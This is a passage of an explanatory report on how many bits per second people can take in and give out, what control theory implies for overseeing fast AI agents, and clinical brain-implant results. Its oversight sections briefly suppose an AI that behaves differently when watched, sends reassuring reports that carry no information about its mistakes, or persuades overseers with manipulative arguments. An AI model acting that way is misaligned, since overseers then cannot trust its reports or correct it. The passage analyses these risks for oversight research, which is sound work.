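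The number of agents a person supervises matters as well as how fast their errors grow. Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that every unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of information. If a person supervises 1,000 independent AI agents and an error in each doubles every minute, the person must supply 1,000 bits a minute, or about 17 per second, which is too much for someone limited to 10 bits per second. A link carrying one megabit per second would raise the limit to 60 million agents, provided that the person could form a million bits' worth of decisions each second.

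### Why delay matters

A controller may receive enough bits per second and still receive them too late. Suppose a person has a megabit-per-second link to the system whose error doubles 100 times a second, and takes a quarter of a second to react. In that time a new error doubles 25 times, which multiplies it by about 34 million, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes one of 34 metres. The person may still have stabilised the system in the mathematical sense, since the error doesn't grow forever, but a real broomstick would have fallen. If the error doubled once a second, it would grow by only 19% during the same delay.

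Noise makes it harder to get information to a controller in time. In Shannon's theory, every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as desired. To get close to that rate, a sender may have to encode a long message as one block, and the receiver may have to wait for the whole block before decoding any of it. That delay is acceptable when downloading a film, but a controller has to act before the block is complete.

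Sahai and Mitter use a stricter measure than ordinary capacity, called anytime capacity, which accounts for how quickly the controller becomes sure of each old bit it received. When errors double at each step, a bit that the controller got wrong d steps ago has done damage proportional to 2^d. The chance that the bit is still wrong has to fall faster than the damage grows. The expected damage shrinks if that chance falls by a factor of three per step, but grows if it falls by a factor of only one and a half, even when the channel's ordinary capacity is more than enough.

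They also prove that when no bit ever arrives with complete certainty, as on many noisy channels, the size of the errors follows at best a power law. Very large errors are then uncommon but far more frequent than under a bell curve. A BCI decoder always has some chance of misreading its user, so its average accuracy could be a poor guide to the worst mistakes of a fast, unstable system controlled through it.

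### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how much a controller gains from looking at what it controls. They compare open-loop control, which acts without looking, with closed-loop control, which measures the system first. They measure success by the reduction in the system's entropy, or uncertainty, and prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

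I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system's state. Each bit allows the controller to reduce the system's entropy by at most one additional bit.

Their example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it, like a push-button switch for a lamp in another room. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button without looking leaves one bit of uncertainty. Someone who looks first gains one bit and can make sure the lamp is off. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, and a person who relies on it can remove exactly that much uncertainty.

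No information is necessary if the room has a master switch that turns the lamp off whatever state it is in. A shutdown mechanism that works on an AI system in any state is also open-loop. An operator can stop the system without knowing what it is doing, but may need to know that to decide whether to stop it.

Touchette and Lloyd point out that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. A lamp that is always off has no entropy, but it is no use to someone who wants to read. Their bound also covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak", because some strategies can break it. One reason is that a controller can combine its current measurement with its memory of earlier ones. Multiplying a person's bits per second by the length of a shift therefore doesn't give a firm limit on what the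 person can control.

### Commanding and judging

The theorems require information to reach a controller, but the controller doesn't have to be a person. Ashby gave the example of a water bath whose temperature needs a correction, up or down, 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If the owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of design choices, the owner has to supply only about 1/36 as many bits, though the thermostat still has to make all 36,500 decisions.

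People delegate to AI in the same way. If an AI system has prepared 1,024 plans, choosing one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or about a second at 10 bits per second. The AI can then carry out the plan at its own speed, making thousands of small corrections without telling the person. A person giving commands at 10 bits per second could therefore direct a very large amount of activity.

Choosing well among 1,024 plans takes far longer than indicating a choice. If each plan is 500 words long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 34 hours. The person would still have to find out whether the plans' claims are true and whether the plans are likely to work.

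The AI could save most of this time by recommending four plans, which take eight minutes to read. The person then supplies 2 bits by choosing among the four, but the AI has already supplied 8 bits by cutting the list from 1,024. If it left out the plan the person would have liked best, the person can't tell from the shortlist.

Giving a command thus takes far fewer bits than knowing which command to give. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful regulator has to form a model of whatever it regulates, and that a brain does this by learning. People can do much of this learning beforehand. An experienced engineer might reject a plan after one line because of something she learned years ago. But her experience will help less if the AI proposes something unlike anything she has seen.

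Most of the information a person needs to judge an AI's actions travels from the machine to the person. A neural link that reads from the brain would add bandwidth from the person to the machine, the direction that carries less information.

Delegation has another drawback, which Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes can cope better with closed roads, but it also gives them more room to pursue aims that aren't the company's. Strict rules reduce that risk but leave drivers less able to deal with surprises. Similarly, approving every action of an AI agent slows it to human speed, while approving only its general plan requires trusting it to choose the individual actions.

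### How much an overseer should see

In the theory covered so far, more information only helps the person in charge, but Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* considers the danger that an overseer might see too much. The post is about iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI in which an overseer answers hard questions by splitting them among many assistants. The AI learns to imitate the whole group, and copies of the AI become the assistants for the next round.

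Christiano worries about "attacks", meaning messages that make an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Using ten copies of the overseer doesn't help if the same argument persuades them all. He proposes breaking each question into pieces so small that no copy sees enough information to contain an attack.

He would feel "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ possible questions to contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. Those set sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 5 and 20 words of English by Shannon's estimate. He trusts the smaller set partly because people could test it. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he expects a deliberate search for dangerous questions to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

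In discussions of the proposal, this is called low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer might spend between 15 minutes and a day on a question and read as much of the material as time allows. They can use common sense and notice when the material as a whole seems odd, but they can also be swayed by a manipulative argument.

The safer arrangement makes the system less capable. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, Christiano expects the translation to get worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. He hopes that large groups of these "impoverished" overseers could still solve very difficult problems, partly by drawing on outside experts, but he leaves the question open. Splitting a task can also go wrong without an attack. One copy might work out what the user wants and another might find the best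 way to get it, and together they could produce an AI that pursues a mistaken idea of the user's wishes instead of checking with the user.

Christiano's thresholds are guesses, and they are strict. An ordinary page of text has about 2,500 bits, so by his standard, reading an AI's report already far exceeds the safe limit. His argument still applies to neural links, because a link that writes to the brain fast enough to help people judge an AI's plans would also give the AI more ways to influence their judgement.

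### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The basic data-rate theorem assumes the controller knows how the system behaves, including the value of λ. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies controllers that know the system's behaviour only approximately. Suppose an error of 10 metres will grow by a factor between 1.9 and 2.1. Even a perfect measurement now leaves two metres of uncertainty at the next step, and the controller needs further information to remove it.

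Control is sometimes possible even when growth is unpredictable. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that works with a finite number of bits when the growth factor varies at random and has no upper limit. But an AI system, unlike a random factor, might react to its controller by behaving differently when it detects that someone is watching.

The effects of an AI's mistakes are unlikely to be linear. A wrong date in a travel booking may have no further effect, or it may lead to a wrong hotel, a missed meeting and a lost contract. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that holding a nonlinear system near one point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region or recovering from any starting position. The bits per second required therefore depend on which of the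 three is the goal.

The theorems also take the goal as given, so the helmsman always aims for the middle of the bridge. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals as well as achieve them, and people often revise their goals when they see what achieving them involves. An AI that reliably held the world to last year's instructions would keep entropy low but give people little control in this wider sense, because it would not respond to their revised goals.

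Finally, the theorems assume that a sensor's errors are random, but people often learn what an AI agent has done from the agent's own report, where the errors may not be random. A sensor that always gives the opposite of the truth does no harm to someone who knows this, because that person can reverse every reading. But if an agent sends the same reassuring report whether or not it has made a mistake, the report carries zero bits about the mistake, even if it is a gigabyte long. In Touchette and Lloyd's formula, I(X;C) is then zero, and an overseer who has only the report can do no better than one who acts without looking, for example by shutting the agent down on a fixed schedule.

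## Laboratory measurements of how fast people take in and give out information

Whether a person can keep up with a fast system depends partly on how many bits per second people can take in and give out. Researchers have measured how fast people do this for most of a century, usually in words per minute or fractions of a second. Zheng and Meister converted many of the results into bits per second, and some of their conversions are much rougher than others.

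### Typing, pointing and speaking

In 2018, Dhakal and colleagues analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. According to The New York Times (2024), the volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, and only a small fraction reached 120, the speed of Zheng and Meister's expert typist. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the average volunteer produced about 4.3 bits per second, less than half the expert's 10. The expert is copying a manuscript, whereas someone writing to an AI system has to work out what to ask for and will often stop typing to do so.

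Pointing is about as fast as expert typing, at least by the usual measure. Paul Fitts found in the 1950s that the time it takes to move a hand to a target depends on how far away the target is compared with its width:

T = a + b log₂(2A/W)

A is the distance, W is the width, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits. Reaching a button 1 centimetre wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 32, or 5 bits, and halving the button's width adds one more bit. Fitts had people move their forearms rapidly between small targets in four different tasks. In bursts of about 20 seconds, practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in every task. At 10 bits per second, the 5-bit movement takes half a second. According to *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011), Fitts's law was one of the main drivers of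 the development and adoption of the computer mouse.

Fitts's bits measure how precisely the hand lands, not how much information the user gives the computer. If the screen shows only "OK" and "Cancel", hitting the right one may be a 5-bit movement, but the choice conveys at most one bit.

Choosing takes time even when the movement is trivial. In 1952, W. E. Hick lit lamps in random order from a set of two to ten and asked people to press the key for each. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and expressed the result in bits. He found a constant rate of about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the options adds about a fifth of a second. According to *Interactive Inference* (2025), Hick's and Fitts's laws both predict how long a person will take by multiplying the bits in a task by a fixed time per bit. Card, Moran and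 Newell used this method in their Model Human Processor, a set of rules of thumb for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks.

The measured information rate of speech depends heavily on how researchers count. Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings in 17 languages and found that speakers conveyed about 39 bits per second in all of them. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) compares this figure, which counts information in the sounds of speech, with Bergey and DeDeo's estimate of about 13 bits per second in the words. A listener who knows the language and the topic can predict many of the sounds, and Zheng and Meister point out that the higher figure still includes much of this redundancy. They also arrive at 13 bits per second, which they calculate from a recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute.

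The average typist can therefore already enter text much faster by dictating it. A 100-word request to an AI system takes about two minutes to type at 51 words a minute and 38 seconds to dictate at 160. Correcting misheard words and hesitating over what to say use up some of the time saved.

### Reading, listening and looking

Zheng and Meister estimate reading speed from eye movements. The eye typically rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which comes to between 28 and 45 characters per second, or 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per character. That is 340 to 540 words a minute. They also write that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, with some loss of comprehension, which implies an ordinary rate of only about 233 words a minute, or 19 bits per second. The estimate from eye movements is probably too high because it ignores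 the time readers spend looking back at earlier words.

Their figure for listening, 13 bits per second, comes from the same recommended narration speed as their figure for talking. That speed is one an audience can follow comfortably, not a measured limit, and many people play podcasts faster.

In a 1956 study of picture recognition, Sziklai showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person once recognised three. If each object is treated as one of 1,000 nouns that an adult would know, it carries about 10 bits, so recognising two in half a second gives a rate of 40 bits per second. This calculation counts only the time the picture was on the screen. Participants could keep working out what they had seen after it disappeared, so their sustained rate was presumably lower.

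| Activity | Basis | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | 51 words a minute | 4.3 |
| Typing, expert | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Pressing a key to match a lamp | Hick's law | 5 |
| Pointing | Fitts's law | 10–12 |
| Speaking, counting words | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Speaking, counting sounds | 17 languages | 39 |
| Listening | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Reading, ordinary speed | 233 words a minute | 19 |
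| Reading, from eye movements | 7–9 letters per fixation | 28–45 |
| Recognising pictures | half-second display | 30–50 |

Language models write much faster than people read or type. Speeds vary with the model and the hardware, but a model that produces 100 tokens a second, or roughly 75 words, writes 4,500 words a minute. That is 19 times as fast as a person reads and 88 times as fast as the average volunteer types. At one bit per character, it is about 375 bits per second, far below Musk's terabits. Even so, a person would need 19 hours to read an hour of that output, and 190 hours to read an hour's output from ten such agents. Dictation or an implant would shorten only the minutes spent giving instructions.

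### The 10-bit estimate

Zheng and Meister's survey starts with the expert typist's 10 bits per second and then looks for whatever is holding the typist back.

Speech at 160 words a minute conveys only 13 bits per second, which suggests that slow fingers are not what limits how fast people give out information. If they were, speech should be far faster, since the voice evolved for communication.

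To test whether slow muscles limit how fast people can give out information, Zheng and Meister turn to a sport in which contestants study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits during the inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Solving the cube took him only a little longer than inspecting it, and Zheng and Meister argue that it would have taken a much larger share of the total time if the hands were a serious bottleneck.

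Cherry also had to remember the cube, which might have slowed his inspection. In the memory sport Speed Cards, contestants inspect a shuffled deck and must wait until five minutes after first seeing it to recall the order. The 2018 record holder inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second, and the much longer wait before recall did not lower it. Munkhshur Narmandakh holds the record for memorising binary digits, with 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

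These contests are good evidence that the hands are not the main limit, but they can't separate seeing from memorising. A contestant may see the whole deck clearly and spend most of the time converting the cards into something memorable. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a measurement of perception that lasts less than a few seconds.

Their figures for video games are less precise. They give top Tetris players about 7 bits per second, but they also write that a piece can have up to 36 placements and that the best players place three or four pieces a second. At log₂ 36 bits per piece, that would be 16 to 21 bits per second. For StarCraft, they assume one bit per action and give 16.7 bits per second in the text but 10 in their summary table. They call many of their numbers rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable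 Slowness of Thinking* gives the range across studies as about 5 to 20 bits per second, which leaves out their own higher figures for reading and pictures. The figure of about 10 bits per second is best taken as an order of magnitude.

The senses take in far more than the roughly 10 bits per second that a whole person transmits. A cone, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, so it can signal around 100 distinguishable levels. Its signal can change about 20 times a second, which gives a capacity of 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. The million fibres of the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so the retina compresses the image at least tenfold. Deeper in the brain, a single neuron firing a few times a second also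 transmits about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister divide an input of a billion bits per second by an output of 10 and get a ratio of 100 million, which they say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. However, they count input and output differently. They leave out anything a reader could have predicted from the typist's output, but count the cones' maximum capacity as the eye's input, even though neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light and most scenes change little from one moment to the next. A consistent count would give a smaller ratio, but the ratio would have to fall by many orders of magnitude to remove the puzzle.

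### What this implies for a neural link

Zheng and Meister predict that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would communicate with it at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. They call the belief that he could communicate faster "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do any one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) different things in the next second. People feel as if they could do all of these at once because all are available, but they can only do them one after another.

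In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that perception, movement and language all run at similar rates, so neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the survey, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

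Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to medical devices. Retinal implants are designed to send raw images to the visual system, but a blind person could instead listen to a computer describe the scene. A paralysed person who can talk could operate an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands and leave the details to its software. On this view, users need to send or receive only a few bits per second, which rarely justifies surgery.

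The prediction about Musk is an extrapolation, since everyone in the survey used their own hands, voice or eyes. Even if the prediction is right, a link that brought everyone up to 10 bits per second would more than double most people's output at a keyboard, since the average volunteer typed at 4.3. They could get about the same gain from dictation.

Musk's forecast of a megabit per second is 20,000 times the highest figure in the table, 50 bits per second, so whether the right number is 10 or 40 hardly matters to it. The difference matters more to anyone hoping for a modest advantage over today's tools, because a device that let people choose words at 40 bits per second would be about three times as fast as speech.

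### Objections about what counts

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks and memories, he found their argument "pretty airtight". He and Pruszynski later replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), published in Nature Neuroscience. Cook (2026) cites the reply in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* as an example of how the estimate has upset people.

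In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith reports Meister's answer that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that nobody has shown him a case. He would like to see proof that someone learned something or responded much faster than expected without being aware of it.

Zheng and Meister examine in detail how much the developing brain learns from early experience. Researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The stripes cut the range of angles a kitten saw from 180 degrees to about 40, so even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a clever reply to the idea that people store, without noticing, everything that reaches their eyes. It does not answer Sauerbrei's point about walking, because a person who trips has to respond to that particular stumble,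 and those responses are not stored in memory.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics shows how high estimates of the information rate of movement can get. He takes 14 major joint groups, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. The result is 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second, and finer angles or more joints would raise it further. Angle uses the estimate to suggest that the mind may limit the body, the opposite of what people usually assume, but he does not present it as a refutation.

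His figure of 465 bits is an upper bound, like an estimate of a typist's output based only on the number of keys on the keyboard. He calculated it as if every posture were equally likely at every moment, but a walker's knees and hips move together, and their next position is easy to predict from the last. A person also couldn't use all 465 bits to send a message.

*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* suggests a way to measure how much of this movement people control. Fitts's law covers only movements towards a target and generally leaves out moving several parts of the body at once. The paper instead defines capacity as the ability to reproduce a movement accurately, so a person performs a movement twice and only the information shared by both performances counts. A dancer who can repeat a complicated routine therefore scores higher than an infant waving its arms, however much the arms move.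 The method could yield a figure well above 10 bits per second for skilled dancers. But dancers repeat a practised routine from memory, so the figure would show how much detail they can control, not how fast they could make up new steps.

It is also unclear whether the rate is constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), Lam and Zénon argue that earlier researchers found a constant rate because they relied on simple choice tasks like Hick's. They studied people tracking a target by hand. People can follow the predictable part of the target's motion with almost no effort, but they have to correct errors when it moves unexpectedly. The information in these corrections, which Lam and Zénon take as a proxy for the brain's processing rate, rose with the difficulty of the task. This fits the idea that people put in only as much mental effort as a task warrants. If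 so, some of the low figures in the survey may describe people who had no reason to go faster, though this seems unlikely for record holders.

Angle's main objection is that an information rate leaves out the experience of sensing and moving. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision is one bit, so a paralysed player with a robotic arm could make it with a very simple implant. But the player would miss out on aiming and throwing, which are the fun of the game and involve far more than 10 bits per second of sensing and movement. Similarly, people who want to see again don't want a verbal description of their children's faces. Zheng and Meister's figures don't measure this loss, since a channel can be good enough for a task and still be a poor substitute for having a body.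 Angle sells implants, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is a fair one. It supports high-capacity implants for patients more than faster communication with AI.

He also warns that reading even a slow stream of choices may require a very detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate.

### Whether thought outruns expression

All these rates describe what people do, which need not reflect how much they are thinking. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second, but this rate doesn't measure how fast she was thinking.

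Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. If a player thinks for three minutes and imagines one move a second, each from about 30 options, her thoughts carry about 5 bits per second. A link that captured all of them would transmit 180 times as much information as her final move, even though she thinks no faster than Zheng and Meister's limit. She could also say the moves aloud, if talking didn't spoil her concentration. So people can leave a lot of thought unexpressed even if they think slowly, and an AI system might learn something from the moves she rejected.

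The game of Twenty Questions is their example of thought without any movement or stimulus. A player has a few seconds to think of something, and a good guesser usually identifies it with 20 yes-or-no questions. Each answer gives at most one bit, and 20 bits can tell apart about a million things. Twenty bits in a few seconds is 10 bits per second or less. This is weak evidence about the speed of thought, because it measures how many things the player could have chosen from, and the player might have thought of several others in the same few seconds without mentioning them.

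Jiang tries to explain why the rate of decisions should be low. A skilled cube solver may decide only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. The rest depends on trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. More electrodes would record the finger movements in greater detail, but the solver would not make decisions any faster. Jiang therefore expects higher-bandwidth links to bring diminishing gains once they have overcome a damaged body or a noisy signal.

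Jiang also appeals to evolution. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies, possibly because muscle works much the same way in all mammals, so commands must arrive on a similar timescale whatever the brain's size. A stream of intentions many times faster than behaviour would need timing outside the range for which brains evolved. This gives some reason to doubt that such a stream exists, but not a strong one, because a rhythm's frequency does not determine how many bits travel in each cycle, and the visual system already processes thousands of parts of an image in parallel.

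Jiang observes that a short sentence carries a rich meaning between people who share a language, a history and a situation. Similarly, an AI system with access to someone's calendar and old messages could book a whole trip from the words "same as last time". The user would get more done without sending information any faster.

Jiang acknowledges that the existing measurements do not rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and says its size "remains an empirical question".

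Researchers could compare a keyboard, a microphone and an implant by giving the same person the same task with each. The person would need to be able to speak and type normally, because otherwise the implant might perform better only by replacing a lost ability. The task could be to mentally make up a sequence from a set of 16 symbols as fast as possible, while a decoder reports each symbol as the person chooses it. At random moments, the researchers would interrupt and ask which symbol the person had just chosen, without revealing the decoder's output.

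If the decoder reported 20 symbols a second and matched the person's answers 90% of the time, Wolpaw and colleagues' formula would give 3.1 bits per symbol, or about 63 bits per second. The researchers would then have to subtract whatever a computer could have predicted from the earlier symbols alone, because people are bad at producing random sequences. If the remaining rate were still several times the rate at which the same person could speak or type, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about neural links. If extra electrodes made the decoder more accurate but the confirmed rate levelled off near the rate of speech, Jiang's prediction would look right. Failing to find a high rate would be harder to interpret, because a poor decoder could miss a fast stream of information.

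Some thoughts might also vanish before the person could answer. The experiment would miss them, but a person who can't recognise a thought a moment later couldn't authorise it as output either.

Meister is planning a related experiment with Ueli Rutishauser of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. According to Neith, they will record individual neurons in epilepsy patients who already have temporary electrodes in the frontal cortex, while the patients do a demanding task such as driving a simulated car. They want to learn why this part of the brain needs so many neurons when people make decisions close to the supposed limit. Many such patients can speak and use their hands, so they would also be suitable for a study comparing an implant, a keyboard and a microphone.

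## Clinical trials of brain implants

Almost everyone who uses an implant to control a computer has lost the use of their hands, their voice or both. Trials with these volunteers have measured how much output a decoder can recover from a human brain and how long the electrodes keep working. They provide only indirect evidence on whether an implant would let a healthy person communicate faster than by typing or speaking.

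### From firing neurons to letters and words

A neuron fires by producing a voltage pulse, called a spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) explain how they turned spikes into speech and cursor movements for the man with ALS whose cursor control they had measured earlier. He is a participant in BrainGate, a long-running series of American implant trials. The software filters out slow voltage changes and counts a spike whenever an electrode's voltage drops below −4.5 times its usual fluctuation. It also measures the power of the remaining signal, which includes spikes from neurons too far away to count individually.

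A single neuron reveals little about which way the user is trying to move. Suppose one fires 30 times a second when he tries to move right and 10 times a second when he tries to move left. In a fiftieth of a second, it will usually fire once or not at all in either case. But 100 such neurons would together fire about 60 times for right and 20 times for left, a difference a decoder can easily detect. Real neurons differ in the direction for which they fire most, so the decoder has to learn how much each electrode should count towards each direction. Calibration relies on the assumption that the user is trying to move straight towards the target, or to hold still once the cursor is there.

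A typing decoder recognises attempted finger movements. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a BrainGate participant with a spinal cord injury, known as T18, whose system distinguished three gestures for each of his ten fingers. These 30 movements were enough for an ordinary keyboard layout.

For speech, the decoder identifies phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Every 80 milliseconds, the network that Card and colleagues built estimates the probability of each of 39 English phonemes. A language model then combines these estimates with a language prior, its estimate of which words are likely. For example, "b" and "p" require nearly the same lip movement, so the neural evidence might favour "a bat on the head" over "a pat on the head" by only 3 to 2. If the language prior makes "pat" 20 times as likely, the combined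 odds are 40 to 3 in favour of "pat". This usually improves the result, but a user who did mean "bat" has to notice the mistake and fix it.

The signals drift because electrodes shift slightly in the brain, neurons stop firing, and activity changes with the user's physical state. If an electrode stops recording a neuron that fires most for rightward movement and starts recording one that fires most for leftward movement, the decoder will move the cursor the wrong way until someone recalibrates it. The speech decoder that Card and colleagues used adapted while the participant talked. It rescaled the signals using his most recent sentences, learned a small correction for each day, and kept training on sentences he had marked as correct. It tested each update on about a third of the new sentences, which it had set aside, and kept the update only if the results improved.

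### Cursor control

Neuralink has tried training software on brain recordings in the way developers train language models on large amounts of unlabelled text before adapting them to particular tasks. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that the company pretrained its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from trial participants, or about 5.7 years of continuous data. Most of the recordings had no labels showing what the participant was trying to do. The software learned recurring patterns in the signals and used them to turn noisy, shifting activity into a steadier input for the decoder.

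Participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration, usually in daily sessions of about ten minutes. With pretraining, some needed only about ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could still use a decoder about 20 months after calibrating it.

Neuralink eventually wants to pool data from many people so that a new user needs little or no calibration, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). Łysoń notes that pooled models have not yet improved live performance. But there is some academic evidence that pooling can help. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), Miller, Bouchard and colleagues pretrained a model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and this improved decoding on eight tasks.

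Six Neuralink participants set personal records with the pretrained software, and three of them beat the company's previous best of 10.39 bits per second. The highest score was 11.32. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, points out that no one outside the company has independently checked the record and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. The record is also the best result of the company's best performer, whereas the 2.90 bits per second of the BrainGate participant with ALS is an average.

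Neuralink says that the implant record, 11.32 bits per second, exceeds the score of most people without a movement disability. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's figure for ordinary mouse use as 8 to 10 bits per second. But Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, practised the grid task every day, unlike most mouse users. According to ElonX, former employee Bliss Chapman holds the company's best mouse score, 17.1 on a 35 by 35 grid. The implant record is about two thirds of that, so an implant seems able to match a casual mouse user but not yet an expert.

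These scores overstate how fast someone could write. On a 35 by 35 grid, 11.32 bits per second means 1.1 net correct selections a second. At that rate, someone choosing letters on an on-screen keyboard would type 66 characters a minute, or about 13 words. Using Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English, that is only 1.1 bits per second. Larger keys would speed the user up somewhat, but each selection on the grid still counts as more than ten bits, even though in writing it might supply only one predictable letter.

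An eye tracker can compete with an implant when the targets are large. When Card and colleagues gave their participant a 6-by-6 grid, he scored 2.59 bits per second with his gaze and 1.67 with the neural cursor. On a 14-by-14 grid, with squares less than half as wide, he scored 0.80 with his gaze and 2.90 with the neural cursor. In daily life, he mostly used his gaze to select the large buttons in the BCI's own menus and the neural cursor to control his computer.

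Neuralink has also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software predicts the user wants, which removes the time spent moving the cursor across the screen. If that time is what limits mouse users, jumping cursors should eventually be much faster than a mouse. The gain will be small if users are limited by how fast they can find the next target and decide to select it.

### Typing and speech

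Writing with implants has become much faster since the first attempts. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, gives speeds of 3 characters a minute for a participant in 2000 and 60 words a minute for the fastest system in 2023. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reports that in 2017 a woman with ALS answered questions at about 24 correct characters a minute, using a cursor controlled through her implant.

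In the BrainGate keyboard study, participant T18 reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with a word error rate of 1.6%. Nature Asia puts that speed at 81% of an able-bodied person's typing speed on a smartphone. The second participant, who had advanced ALS, reached 47 characters a minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that participants could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences.

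T18 began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and roughly tripled his speed with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* notes that the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy stayed stable during this time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from T18, who was learning to type with fingers he couldn't move. More electrodes might not have helped him much at that stage.

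Speech is faster than typing for implant users too. The participant in the study by Card and colleagues averaged 56 words a minute with his implant, compared with about 7 through people trained to understand him and about 6 with a head-controlled mouse. Over nearly two years he used the implant to produce 183,060 sentences and almost two million words, and he held a full-time job. Once his carers could start the system without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day. The carers needed about 20 minutes to connect it, and it could then run for up to 19 hours.

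The study's best accuracy and its average speed come from different conditions. When the participant tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute. He later switched to silently mouthing words, which tired him less. In tests with on-screen sentences, this raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but lowered accuracy to 96.5%.

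His own conversations were harder to decode. He rated 53.3% of sentences as completely correct, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning that about two thirds or more of the words were right. The remaining 7.7% were wrong. One of the sentences he called mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A reader could not tell which of those words he had intended. His ratings are the only measure of accuracy for these conversations, because nobody else knew what he was trying to say.

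A Neuralink participant has reportedly reached 75 words a minute with a word error rate of 5.8%. That is faster but less accurate than the BrainGate participant, who reached 50 words a minute in silent copying. It is less than half the 160 words a minute of comfortable speech.

The BrainGate participant's totals fit Musk's estimate that people average less than one bit per second. He communicated two million words in the 3,800 hours the system was on, an average of about 8.6 words a minute, or 0.7 bits per second. He could speak more than six times as fast whenever he wanted, so the decoder didn't limit his average.

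### The Paradromics benchmark

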